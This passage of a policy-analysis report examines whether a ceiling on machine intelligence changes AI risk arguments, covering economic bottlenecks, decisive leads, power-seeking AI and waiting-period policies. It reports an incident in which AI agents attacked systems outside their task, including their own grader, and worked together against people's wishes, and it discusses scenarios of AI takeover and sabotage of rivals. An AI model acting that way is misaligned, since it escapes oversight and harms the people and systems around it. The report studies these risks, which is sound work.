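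Several loops can therefore produce acceleration together even if each is too weak to do so alone. In the version Cunningham and colleagues use, the strengths of the software loop and the economic loops add up, and acceleration requires a total above 1. If the software loop has a strength of about 0.6, as the comparison of 9% with 15% suggests, the economic loops would have to contribute more than 0.4. They would also act more slowly, since companies have to earn the money, order the chips and build the data centres.

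### Beyond the measured range

All these estimates come from human-led research on AI that was mostly below human level. They are also open to Thorstad's complaint about Turing, that one point on a curve does not show where the curve goes, and to Ord's warning that returns over a finite range cannot show whether growth will explode.

This uncertainty is smaller for the capped argument, which depends only on returns up to a hundred times the human level. But even within that range, early measurements can be a poor guide to later returns. If the ratio is 1.07 and the other assumptions are the same as in the table of measured returns, the first tenfold gain in efficiency takes between five and six months, and the second takes about five. If the ratio instead fell to 0.45 after the first tenfold gain, measurements from the first five months would be the same, but the second gain would take almost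 two and a half years.

Ord therefore recommends looking at other evidence, such as whether returns are rising or falling and how far generation times can shrink. The growing boost AI gives to engineers is evidence of this kind, and it counts against an early stall.

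## What a hundredfold gain in intelligence could do in the world

If machines improve themselves to a hundred times the human level of intelligence before reaching a ceiling, people outside the laboratories might not notice the ceiling. In a cancer trial, for example, researchers would have to wait for patients to respond to treatment whether the trial's designers were a hundred times as intelligent as people or infinitely intelligent.

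### When the ceiling matters

Amdahl's law shows when the ceiling would make a difference. If AI makes a share p of a process k times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole process speeds up by this factor:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

The table gives original calculations for a hundredfold gain in intelligence and an unlimited one. They simplify by treating the hundredfold gain as a hundredfold gain in speed on the work AI can do.

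| Share of the process that AI speeds up | Speed-up with a hundredfold gain | Speed-up with an unlimited gain |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.98 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 9.2 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 50 times | 100 times |
| 99.9% | 91 times | 1,000 times |
| 100% | 100 times | No limit |

A research project might need nine years of thinking and one year of waiting for results. A hundredfold gain would cut the thinking to 33 days, so the project would take about 13 months. Removing the ceiling would save only those 33 days. But if waiting took up 0.1% of the ten years, the project would take about 40 days with the ceiling and less than four days without it.

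The ceiling starts to matter a lot when the slow part makes up less than about 1% of the original process. Above that, the slow part takes up most of the remaining time, so shortening it helps more than raising the ceiling.

### The marginal returns to intelligence

In October 2024, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, suggested that people discuss "the marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much extra intelligence helps with a task and how soon. He also suggested looking for the other inputs that hold progress back once intelligence is plentiful. The economist Benjamin Jones quotes this passage in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) and builds a model around it.

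In the model, a laboratory divides a fixed budget between people and machines to make the fastest progress. The result depends on what share of the research tasks AI can do, how good AI is at them, and how much the remaining tasks slow overall progress. A 1% improvement in AI speeds up progress by 1% times the share of the budget spent on machines, so if that share is 30%, progress speeds up by 0.3%. As AI improves, the laboratory spends a smaller share of its budget on it, so each further improvement helps less.

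The strictest version of the model, in which no task can replace another, gives the same results as Amdahl's law. Suppose AI can do 90% of the tasks and is at first as cost-effective as people. A 1% improvement in AI's cost-effectiveness then speeds up progress by 0.9%. Once AI is a hundred times as cost-effective as people, it takes up about 8% of the budget, and another 1% improvement speeds up progress by less than 0.1%.

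The ceiling matters more if the laboratory can partly work around the slow tasks, for example by simulating a molecule instead of making it. With an elasticity of substitution of 1/2, a hundredfold gain at 90% of the tasks makes progress 28 times as fast, and an unlimited gain makes it 100 times as fast. The ceiling would therefore take away most of this laboratory's potential speed, though it would barely slow a laboratory that can't work around the slow tasks.

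### What faster coding has done for software

Software is a good place to look for bottlenecks because AI has sped up one stage of the work far more than the others. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers who did not.

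Tools that complete a line of code as the developer types raised coding activity by 40%. Adding agents that write code alongside the developer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work on their own brought it to 180%. But Eastwood reports in the MIT Sloan School of Management article *AI boosts worker productivity* that developers with AI started only 50% more projects and released only 30% more software.

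The gap is slightly smaller than it looks from the headline figures. The researchers did not calculate how the autonomous agents affected releases, because these agents cannot release software themselves. The 30% is therefore easier to compare with the 140%. For the agents that work alongside a developer, IT Brew reports 741% more lines of code, 65% more proposed changes and 20% more releases.

The researchers blame the human parts of the process, such as reviewing changes, testing and deciding what users want. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, so more AI is a poor replacement for missing human work.

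By this report's own rough calculation, a ceiling would matter little here. If Amdahl's law held exactly and AI sped up only the coding, these results would imply that coding used to be about 40% of the work behind a release. Making coding a hundred times as fast would then raise releases by 64%, and making it infinitely fast would raise them by 65%.

The other 60% could become faster. Mert Demirer, one of the researchers, expects AI to take over some of the later steps as it improves, and suggests that companies use smaller teams and move people to the stages that slow the work. But releasing more software may not lead people to use more of it. The number of new apps in four large app stores has risen since early 2025 without a matching rise in downloads, and faster development does not give people more time to use apps.

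Since Amodei wrote about marginal returns, AI has made far faster progress in mathematics than developers have in releasing software. When AI settled the exponent of matrix multiplication, it didn't have to satisfy customers or wait for experiments, and a computer could check the proof. In most fields, people still do much of the checking. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that this checking will be the last bottleneck, and that even if AI did 99% of the work, the 1% that people spent on oversight would hold back growth. By Amdahl's law, that 1% would limit the speed-up to 100 times, and machines at a hundredfold ceiling would reach about 50 times.

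### Can intelligence speed up experiments?

The table assumes that the slow part of a process stays slow. Loosemore and Goertzel argue that more intelligent researchers would find ways to speed it up. They accept that extra effort cannot speed up some processes, just as nine women cannot produce a baby in one month, but say that other experiments take longer than they need to. For example, engineers who study how chips form may have to wait for a silicon crystal to grow, but a more intelligent researcher might design a tiny experiment that yields the same information sooner.

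Loosemore and Goertzel's main argument is that it would be an implausible coincidence if science were short of researchers and also already running experiments as fast as physics allows, since the two limits are unrelated. Companies complain that good researchers are scarce and expensive, but not that nature is too slow. Loosemore and Goertzel expect that doubling the number of scientists would lead to faster experimental methods, and they conclude that slow experiments are unlikely to stop AI from reaching 1,000 times the human level.

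This is a good reason to think that experiments could be faster, but it does not show how much faster. Companies complain about researchers because thinking is expensive today. If it cost a hundredth as much, they might well complain instead about how long natural processes take. The argument is also stronger for computing than for medicine, because many computing experiments are short, though they need chips. A trial that tests whether a drug stops cancer from coming back within five years takes at least five years, unless researchers find an earlier sign that reliably predicts the result.

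If Loosemore and Goertzel are right, the ceiling matters more. Suppose that AI also finds a way to run the ten-year project's experiments ten times as fast. The year of waiting shrinks to about five weeks, and the whole project takes 69 days, which is 53 times as fast as before. With unlimited intelligence and equally fast experiments, it would be 100 times as fast. The ceiling therefore reduces the possible speed-up by almost half, compared with about 8% when the experiments took a year.

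Some delays come from institutions. Benjamin Jones describes an economist who, to use US government data, has to get the Census Bureau's approval, work with the data at a special research centre and have the results cleared before publishing them. A more intelligent economist would write a better application, but officials would still have to read it. The officials could also use AI, if the law and their employers allowed it.

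EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* adds that more research has not reliably brought faster growth. The share of American workers who were inventors more than quadrupled between 1980 and 2020, while productivity growth lagged. This is only weak evidence about the effects of a hundredfold gain in intelligence, since the extra inventors were no more intelligent than the earlier ones.

### Weak links in the economy

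Economists use the term "weak links" for tasks that hold back everything else. The standard example is the space shuttle Challenger, which would have broken apart in 1986 even with better engines, because cold weather had made a rubber seal brittle.

Another economist, Charles Jones, has built a model of a whole economy with weak links, together with Christopher Tonetti. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), every task is essential, and total output can never exceed what the scarcest task allows. If machines become infinitely good at tasks that account for a share s of GDP, and nothing else changes, output is multiplied by this factor:

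(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Jones and Tonetti set σ (sigma), the elasticity of substitution between tasks, at 0.3. Software makes up about 2% of American GDP. Infinitely good software would raise GDP by less than 1% at their value of σ, and by about 2% if σ were 1/2. They also assume that work a person could do remotely on a computer accounts for a third of GDP. With σ at 0.3, infinite productivity at all of that work would raise GDP by less than a fifth.

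The next table extends their formula to finite gains, with original calculations of how much GDP rises when machines become better at that third of the economy.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Twofold gain | Tenfold gain | Hundredfold gain | Unlimited gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 14% | 19% | 19% | 19% |
| 1/2 | 20% | 43% | 49% | 50% |
| 3/4 | 24% | 80% | 148% | 238% |
| 1 | 26% | 115% | 364% | No limit |

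With Jones and Tonetti's value for how easily tasks can replace one another, even a ceiling at ten times the human level would not make GDP noticeably lower than it would be with no ceiling. Doubling productivity would give about three-quarters of the benefit of making it infinite. The height of the ceiling matters only when tasks can replace one another fairly easily.

These figures are probably too low, because they leave out what happens to the people who used to do the cognitive work. If all of them moved into the remaining jobs and did them as well as the people already there, GDP would rise by almost 50% with σ at 0.3. That is far more than 19%, but a ceiling at a hundredfold gain in intelligence would still barely change the rise in GDP.

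GDP may also miss some of the most important effects. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) suggests that AI might help medical researchers give people several more decades of healthy life. Those extra years could matter more to people than the extra growth.

### More tasks or better machines?

The calculations above assume that the set of tasks machines can do stays the same. Historically, most growth has come from adding to that set. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had automated no more tasks after 1950, they would have lost at least 87% of the productivity growth they achieved by 2023, even with machines improving as fast as they actually did. The estimate is rough because it relies on ChatGPT's judgement of when businesses automated each task. With a lower elasticity, the estimate falls to 57%. Both figures suggest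 that a limit on which tasks AI can do would hold back growth more than a limit on how well AI does them.

Charles Jones (2026) writes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a desktop computer now has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times as productive. American income per person has kept growing at about 2% a year. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Machines at a hundred times the human level could make that decision too, so they may do more than the history of computing would lead us to expect.

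Jones and Tonetti also simulate the future, with AI helping to produce the ideas that lead to further automation. If automation continues at the pace of American business as a whole, growth rises to only 2.5% a year by 2075. In 2060, people are just 13% richer than they would be without acceleration.

Growth is much faster if machines everywhere improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry. In the March 2026 version of the model, income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always require people. In newer figures from Charles Jones's May 2026 talk, also called *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040.

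If people must always do even a few essential tasks, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which is 0.5% a year in the model.

A ceiling on machine productivity would prevent infinite income and limit how fast the economy could grow, but it would not necessarily stop growth. If machines could do every task, including building more machines, the economy could keep growing at a steady percentage rate until it ran short of land, energy or materials.

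The strongest disagreement with these forecasts is about robots. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) predicts that robots will do general physical work as well as people by around 2030, and that growth will reach at least 30% a year by 2040. On this view, the elasticity stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human, and the next limit is likely to be energy. An economy grows a hundredfold in less than 18 years at 30% a year, compared with about 38 years at 13%.

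Jones and Tonetti would accept much of this reasoning, since their own model explodes once machines can do everything. They differ from Bayesian Investor on when that will happen. Bayesian Investor's date depends on physical tasks following the same trend as the computer tasks in METR's tests. That is a large assumption, because a robot also needs hardware that can do the work.

### High speed with a modest gain in intelligence

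Machines might bring about some of these changes without becoming a hundred times as intelligent as people. Chalmers points out that even if intelligence stops increasing early, a limited gain combined with a large increase in speed would still produce some of the effects of an intelligence explosion.

Chalmers supposes that the machines in Solomonoff's model of ever-faster computers also become 10% more intelligent each time their speed doubles. After seven doublings, in just under four years, they would be 128 times as fast as people but less than twice as intelligent. This would be a failed explosion by Chalmers's definitions, which leave out speed, but each machine could do more than a century of human thinking in a year.

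Loosemore and Goertzel consider speed the more dependable route. Engineers have been making computers faster for decades, whereas better ways of thinking may run into limits that nobody understands yet.

Speed is a weaker substitute for intelligence in fields that rely on slow experiments. Suppose researchers need 20 rounds of testing, each lasting a month, to find a better battery material. Although an equally able mind that was a hundred times faster would choose each material almost at once, the search would still take 20 months. A more intelligent mind might choose materials well enough to finish in two rounds, or two months. The faster mind would be at much less of a disadvantage in mathematics, where there are no experiments to wait for.

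### A lead over rivals

A ceiling on machine intelligence could affect power even if it hardly affected the economy, because power depends on how far one side is ahead of another. Loosemore and Goertzel expect governments to do everything they can to build a self-improving AI before their rivals, much as the United States did with the Apollo programme.

Suppose that the AI systems of two countries double in capability every three months, and that one country is six months behind. Without a ceiling, the leader's systems always remain four times as capable. If there is a ceiling, the other country reaches it six months after the leader does and catches up. A ceiling would therefore turn a permanent lead in intelligence into a temporary one, as long as the leader did not use those six months to stop its rival.

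How much the leader could achieve in that time depends on how much of its work AI can speed up. If AI at the ceiling can speed up 90% of its weapons research, six months would bring as much progress as 4.6 years did before, compared with five years if there were no ceiling. If AI can speed up 99.9% of the research, six months would bring 45 years of progress with the ceiling and 500 without it. The leader would also have to build the weapons, and manufacturing is slower than research.

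Attackers face fewer bottlenecks than builders because an economy needs all its essential links, and breaking one can be enough to cause great damage. Charles Jones gives the example of someone who uses an AI with superhuman programming skills to hack the financial system. He concludes that weak links may delay the benefits of AI and bring some of its dangers forward.

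## Which risk assessments depend on the height of the ceiling

Hacking the financial system might take somewhat more programming skill than the best people have, but it doesn't take a machine a hundred times as intelligent as a person. So some dangers of AI would exist even under a low ceiling. The table compares four common arguments for serious risk. "No explosion" means that AI reaches roughly the human level and improves only gradually from there. "Holds" means that the ceiling does not undermine the argument, not that the argument is correct.

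| Argument | Unlimited rise | Hundredfold ceiling | No explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines become too capable to oversee | Holds, and oversight has to keep improving | Holds, but the machines eventually stop improving | Much weaker |
| Change comes too fast for institutions | Holds | Holds until the plateau | Holds if progress is still very fast |
| One project gains a decisive lead | The lead can last for ever | The leader has to act before others catch up | Weak, unless the leader has far more chips |
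| Human-level systems do harm in large numbers | Holds | Holds | Holds |

### Machines too capable to oversee

The best-known version of this argument comes from Bostrom and Yudkowsky. As Thorstad sets it out, it has three premises:

- Self-improving machines will rapidly become far more intelligent than people, so the future will depend largely on what the machines want.
- Almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so the machines may want things that are bad for people. Bostrom calls this the orthogonality thesis.
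- Power and resources are useful for almost any goal, so machines with the wrong goals would tend to take them from people. Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence.

None of these premises requires intelligence to rise without limit. If people could not check the plans of a machine a hundred times as intelligent as they are, ruling out a machine a thousand times as intelligent would do little to reduce the risk.

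One benefit of a ceiling is that researchers could study the same kind of machine for years, and their methods of supervising it would not go out of date with every new model. But this helps only if people are still in control when machines reach the ceiling.

Progress toward the ceiling is itself also risky. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes Anthropic's warning that today's rare cases of misalignment (models pursuing goals their developers did not intend) "could compound as the models build their successors". Ord adds that a single AI with the wrong goals could deliberately corrupt every system that came after it.

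A higher ceiling allows more generations, and each one could introduce a lasting flaw that nobody notices. Suppose the chance of this is 2% per generation. If each generation doubles intelligence, a hundredfold rise takes seven generations, and the chance of at least one such flaw is 13%. A millionfold rise takes 20 generations, and the chance is 33%. But if each generation adds only 10%, a hundredfold rise takes 49 generations, and the chance is 63%. The size of the steps can therefore matter more than the height of the ceiling, although people might find flaws more easily when each step is small.

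The ceiling matters most if it is low. *How Smart Are Humans?* suggests that people may owe much of their advantage over other animals to language, a one-off gain that machines could not repeat. The result might be "AI geniuses, but not AI gods". The essay also suggests that supervising such systems, or cutting them off from the outside world, would be more realistic than doing the same with a vastly superior mind.

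A commenter objects that a group of AIs can be far more intelligent than any group of people even if no single member is, and that such a group would be just as hard to oversee. The author largely accepts this for AIs that interact freely over a long period. But people could keep the AIs apart and still get useful work from them, or make sure each one had acceptable goals before letting it work with others. These options would be an advantage of a low ceiling, but companies would have to give up some productivity to use them.

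Thorstad argues that anyone who rejects the first premise no longer has the original reason to fear the other two. He applies this to published estimates of the risk of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, including 10% from Ord and 3% from MacAskill. He thinks such estimates have no firm scientific basis insofar as they rely on arguments like Bostrom and Yudkowsky's.

His objection is strong if AI stalls near the human level. It is weaker if growth merely fails to accelerate, because machines that reached a hundred times the human level at a steady rate would be just as hard to oversee as machines that got there faster. Slower growth would mainly give people more time to prepare.

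### Change too fast for institutions

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, a wise, tree-like character in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello, and AI to the hobbits trying to hurry him. The argument assumes that AI creates new dangers faster than governments, courts and companies can respond, and that these institutions cannot speed up enough to keep pace. Because the argument is about speed, it doesn't depend on whether machines ever become a hundred times as intelligent as people.

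Many people now expect human-level AI soon but are not especially worried about it. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suspects that they disagree with worried people mostly about what happens next, because they expect AI to take a long time to transform the physical world. She suggests measuring takeoff by progress in fields such as batteries, robotics and spacecraft. The measure is how many years of progress at the old human pace these fields would make in each calendar year if AI did all the intellectual work.

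Ord's tenfold speed-up is the clearest example of a risk from speed alone, because it leaves the shape of the growth curve unchanged. Ord thinks it would introduce many of the dangers of an intelligence explosion. A parliament that took two years to pass a law would be regulating systems 20 years of progress ahead of those it had first debated. If a company released a model every four months, each one would be more than three years of progress ahead of the last.

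Large jumps between models are dangerous because society has less chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful systems cause. Ord also expects AI to speed up the creation of risks more than the work that reduces them. The speed-up would be much less dangerous if safety research, companies' deliberations and lawmaking also became ten times as fast, but legislatures still have to hold hearings and voters need time to form opinions.

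The height of the ceiling determines how long AI would keep outpacing institutions. At ten times the human pace, AI would take eight years to reach a ceiling 80 years of human progress away, but only two years to reach one 20 years away. With the lower ceiling, institutions could start to catch up after two years, because the machines would have stopped changing. With the higher ceiling, they would be behind for much longer. The first two years would be the same in both cases, unless progress slowed as it approached the lower ceiling.

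Current progress is much slower than this. METR's central estimate for Anthropic is only a twofold speedup, and Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, report that METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, already considers the acceleration a reason to slow down, because AI could improve faster than people learn to understand and control it.

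### One project gains a decisive lead

The argument about a decisive lead assumes that one project gets ahead, that self-improvement widens its advantage, and that the project can turn this advantage into lasting control. A ceiling makes a lead in intelligence temporary, so a leader that wants lasting control has to act before its follower catches up.

The size of the gap between the two projects depends on how the leader's head start compares with how long the climb takes. The table gives original calculations using the growth equation with a ceiling at a hundred times the human level. Both projects follow the same curve, but the follower starts later. The climb from 10 to 90 times the human level takes seven weeks in the fast case and 4.4 years in the slow case.

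| Climb from 10 to 90 | Lead | Follower's level when the leader reaches 90 | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven weeks | Six months | 2.2 | 41 times |
| Seven weeks | Three months | 4.8 | 19 times |
| Seven weeks | One month | 17.5 | 5 times |
| 4.4 years | Six months | 84 | 1.07 times |

If the climb takes seven weeks and the leader is six months ahead, the leader is almost at the ceiling while the follower is only about twice as intelligent as a person. For the next 19 weeks, the leader stays above 90 and the follower stays below 10. The follower then makes the same climb and the advantage disappears. With the slow climb, a six-month lead never produces an overwhelming advantage.

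Without a ceiling, the leader in the fast case would become infinitely intelligent while the follower was at twice the human level. With a ceiling at 1,000, the leader would be about 440 times as intelligent as the follower when the leader reached 900. A higher ceiling increases this advantage but does not give the leader more time, because the follower is still six months behind.

During those 19 weeks, the leader might sabotage its rival's computers, buy up the supply of chips or persuade a government to shut the rival down. Some of these actions would take days and others years. A country with nuclear weapons would still have them, no matter how intelligent its opponent's machines became. The lead argument therefore needs a further premise, that the leader could finish some decisive action before the follower catches up.

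A follower that catches up in intelligence may still not restore the balance of power. A leader with ten times as many chips could run ten times as many copies of an equally intelligent machine. Ord also thinks weaknesses in the first system could hold back its successors, so the follower may get stuck at a lower ceiling.

Forethought expects different kinds of intelligence explosion to distribute power differently. If better software alone can drive the explosion, power goes to whoever owns the chips and the best algorithms, most likely in the United States. A single company could end up with that power. If progress also depends on better chips, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands gain influence through their role in the supply chain. If it depends on making far more chips, countries that can expand their industry quickly, such as China and the Gulf states, become more important.

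A low ceiling on software could spread power more widely, because the leading company would run out of software improvements and need other companies' factories to continue. In this case, the risk assessment depends heavily on the height of the software ceiling, not on the ultimate limit of intelligence.

### Could one project pull ahead of the world?

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that a small project could suddenly overtake everyone else, however high the ceiling is. He thinks of intelligence as skill at many mental tasks, which depends on thousands of well-made components. A project would have to improve a large share of these components faster than the rest of the world does. Better software makes further improvement easier for everyone who has access to it. A project that kept its advances secret would stop others from building on them, but it would also lose the income it needed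 to grow.

Hanson compares the idea of a local explosion to a medieval person's idea of industry. Industry took thousands of inventions in thousands of places, but someone who knew only that it would be powerful and would involve iron and coal might have imagined a single blacksmith forging it and then ruling the town.

Competition between today's AI companies partly supports Hanson, because no company has kept its advances to itself for long enough to leave the others far behind. In Lotz (2026), *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Amodei describes the leading American companies as rarely more than a few months apart.

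Since Hanson made the argument in 2014, the leading projects have stopped being small, and general training methods have improved many skills at once, which makes the need for thousands of separate components less of an obstacle. If the climb took only seven weeks, a lead of a few months would also be enough for a large temporary advantage. Hanson's objection is strong against a takeover by an obscure project with few resources, but weaker against one by a large company that starts with a small lead and improves its AI very quickly.

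### Human-level systems in large numbers

AI might not need to go far beyond the human level to take control. A company could outcompete ordinary ones without employing a single genius if its employees all had the same goal, thought at machine speed and could pass on everything they knew. *How Smart Are Humans?* calls it implausible that unchecked AI systems would fail to gain most of the power on Earth, even if they were basically equivalent to simulated people.

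The argument from large numbers assumes that companies deploy very many capable systems, that the systems' goals sometimes conflict with people's, and that the systems cooperate well enough to overcome human resistance. Amodei calls such a population a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", which Quartz describes as millions of AI systems more intelligent than Nobel laureates. The population's size depends on the number of chips and how efficiently the software uses them, so a limit on computing power would matter more to this argument than a ceiling on intelligence.

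The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith makes a related argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He considers systems that can plan, that understand how power would help them reach their goals, and that outperform the best people at some important tasks, such as research, strategy or persuasion. His argument has six steps:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems.
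2. People have strong incentives to build them.
3. It is much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build flawed ones that people still want to use.
4. Some of the flawed systems seek power in ways that do great damage.
5. The problem grows until people have permanently lost nearly all their power.
6. This loss is an existential catastrophe.

None of these steps requires an intelligence explosion. Carlsmith gave each step a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true, and multiplied them to get about a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070, which he later raised to more than 10%. Thorstad's objection to the singularity hypothesis doesn't affect the structure of this argument, although a critic can still dispute the individual steps. A fast explosion would make the fifth step more likely, because people would have less time to correct their mistakes.

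Amodei describes an incident that gives the argument some support. A swarm of OpenAI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, including the program that was grading them. Some agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal. In September 2026, Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

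The incident shows that current systems can work together against people's wishes. It is weaker evidence that they could cause a catastrophe, because Amodei's prediction requires more capable agents. But that prediction covers a year of progress or less, so a ceiling at a hundred times the human level would offer no protection.

People already live among millions of human-level minds with conflicting goals, and laws, police and rivals usually keep them in check. This is some reason to think human-level AI would be manageable, but these checks work partly because people disagree with one another. Copies of the same AI might all share a harmful goal. They would also share weaknesses, so testing one copy could reveal weaknesses in all of them.

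### What surveys ask researchers

Surveys have asked AI researchers about the speed of a takeoff and its possible outcomes. Thorstad cites a 2016 survey of researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that superintelligence would arrive within two years of human-level AI. More than half gave a probability above 40% to a weaker form of the intelligence explosion argument, and preliminary results from a 2022 survey were similar.

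The weaker argument was that if AI did nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times as fast within five years. This is close to Ord's example. A researcher could accept the argument and still expect machine intelligence to level off soon afterwards.

In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction, depending on the wording of the question. None of these questions was about how high machine intelligence could rise, so the answers cannot show how many researchers would worry less if they knew there was a ceiling.

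The surveys also came before METR measured the speed-up at Anthropic, and some forecasters have changed their minds since then. Lifland and colleagues now expect that, unless companies deliberately slow down, AI will become good enough at research in 2027 for a company to prefer it to a team of the best human researchers. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano predicts AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months and has called for a pause. These are only a few prominent people, many of whom were already worried about AI, so their views can't substitute for a new survey.

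### Levels and rates in company frameworks

AI companies publish frameworks that set out which abilities would require stronger safeguards. At the end of 2025, the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all had thresholds for automated AI research. Some of these thresholds are defined by a level of ability and others by a rate of progress.

| Company | Level of ability | Rate of progress |
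|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI can fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely | AI could fit two years of progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one |
| OpenAI | AI is a superhuman research scientist | AI produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
| Google DeepMind | AI can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | AI has made progress substantially faster than in the past |

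Either condition was enough to reach OpenAI's highest threshold, "Critical". OpenAI also had a lower threshold for AI that helped each researcher as much as a good mid-career engineer would.

None of these thresholds depends on a ceiling far above the human level. AI could cross all of them even if its intelligence stopped rising at a hundred times the human level, and perhaps even if it stopped at three times. This makes the thresholds more useful, because people can act on them without knowing where the explosion will end.

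Rate thresholds may give too little warning of a very fast climb. If AI went from 10 to 90 times the human level in seven weeks, it would reach the plateau before anyone could observe several months of rapid progress. OpenAI's alternative condition, a superhuman research scientist, could have given an earlier warning. Level thresholds might miss a dramatic speedup in research if it came before AI could fully automate anyone's job.

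Rate thresholds also depend on which baseline the present is compared with. METR's central estimate of a doubling at Anthropic is close to two years of progress in one year, but METR and the company's framework may use different baselines. Lifland and colleagues calculate from METR's figures that AI alone speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.7.

### Policies that act on speed

Ord lists several possible restrictions on recursive self-improvement, including monthly caps on how much capability can rise, pauses at certain capability levels, and bans on some methods. Monthly caps limit the speed of improvement, while a pause creates a temporary ceiling well below any that physics would impose.

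His proposal that leading laboratories report their generation times is more modest. Shorter generations would be an early sign that the cycle was speeding up, so a regulator could act before capability had risen far. But reporting alone would not slow the cycle, and the regulator would also need to know how much each generation improved on the last.

A waiting period would lengthen the cycle directly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, speed limits that prevent full recursive self-improvement, and measures to pace AI development. For the speed limits, he suggests a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company can use a much more capable model to improve future ones. A government agency could extend the wait substantially.

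Suppose that each generation doubles intelligence and that all progress stops during a 60-day wait for each generation. Going from 10 to 90 times the human level takes slightly more than three doublings, so the waits would add about six months, and the climb could no longer take seven weeks. A hundredfold rise from the human level takes about seven doublings, so the waits would add about 14 months.

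During the wait, research would continue with the previous AI model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposal in the AI Futures Project's latest takeoff model. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days, because the previous AI model was only slightly behind the new one. Amodei had earlier argued that gaining even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risks, but by these estimates his proposed wait would gain much less.

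Anthropic has chosen the shorter wait for itself. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model to improve future ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* (2026) describes this as a sign of the pressure on companies to balance safety with investors' demand for new models. Amodei calls the wait an experiment and says Anthropic may lengthen it.

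The mathematician Olle Häggström considers Anthropic's 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he supposes that people lose control of AI after six more generations and that progress stops completely during each wait. Even on these favourable assumptions, the policy would delay the loss of control by only 84 days. Häggström thinks Anthropic should stop developing more powerful AI altogether, whatever its competitors do.

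Anthropic has also delayed the start of pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic used the time to move staff to security and monitoring and to fix more than 18,000 security issues. Lotz quotes Amodei as calling the delay "very substantial" in such a close race.

The growth equation supports Amodei on this point. If a company with a three-month lead waited six weeks before a seven-week climb, and its rival did not wait, its advantage when it reached 90 times the human level would fall from 19-fold to about ninefold. A rule that made both companies wait would leave the lead unchanged. Amodei therefore wants governments to help companies slow down together.

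Critics raised related doubts about an earlier Anthropic proposal for a slowdown. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that a pause was impossible and that he did not believe the company really wanted one. Outlook Business' *Anthropic Says AI Can Build Itself, Asks Rivals to Slow Down* reports that David Sacks, a former adviser to President Trump, accused Anthropic of racing ahead while asking the government to protect people from it. These objections are about motives and competition, so they would apply equally with or without a ceiling.

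Amodei opposes a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and people would lose its benefits. He believes companies can make the risks very small with the right choices. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, replies that making the risks that small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. He and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project want the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, they would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing its lead.
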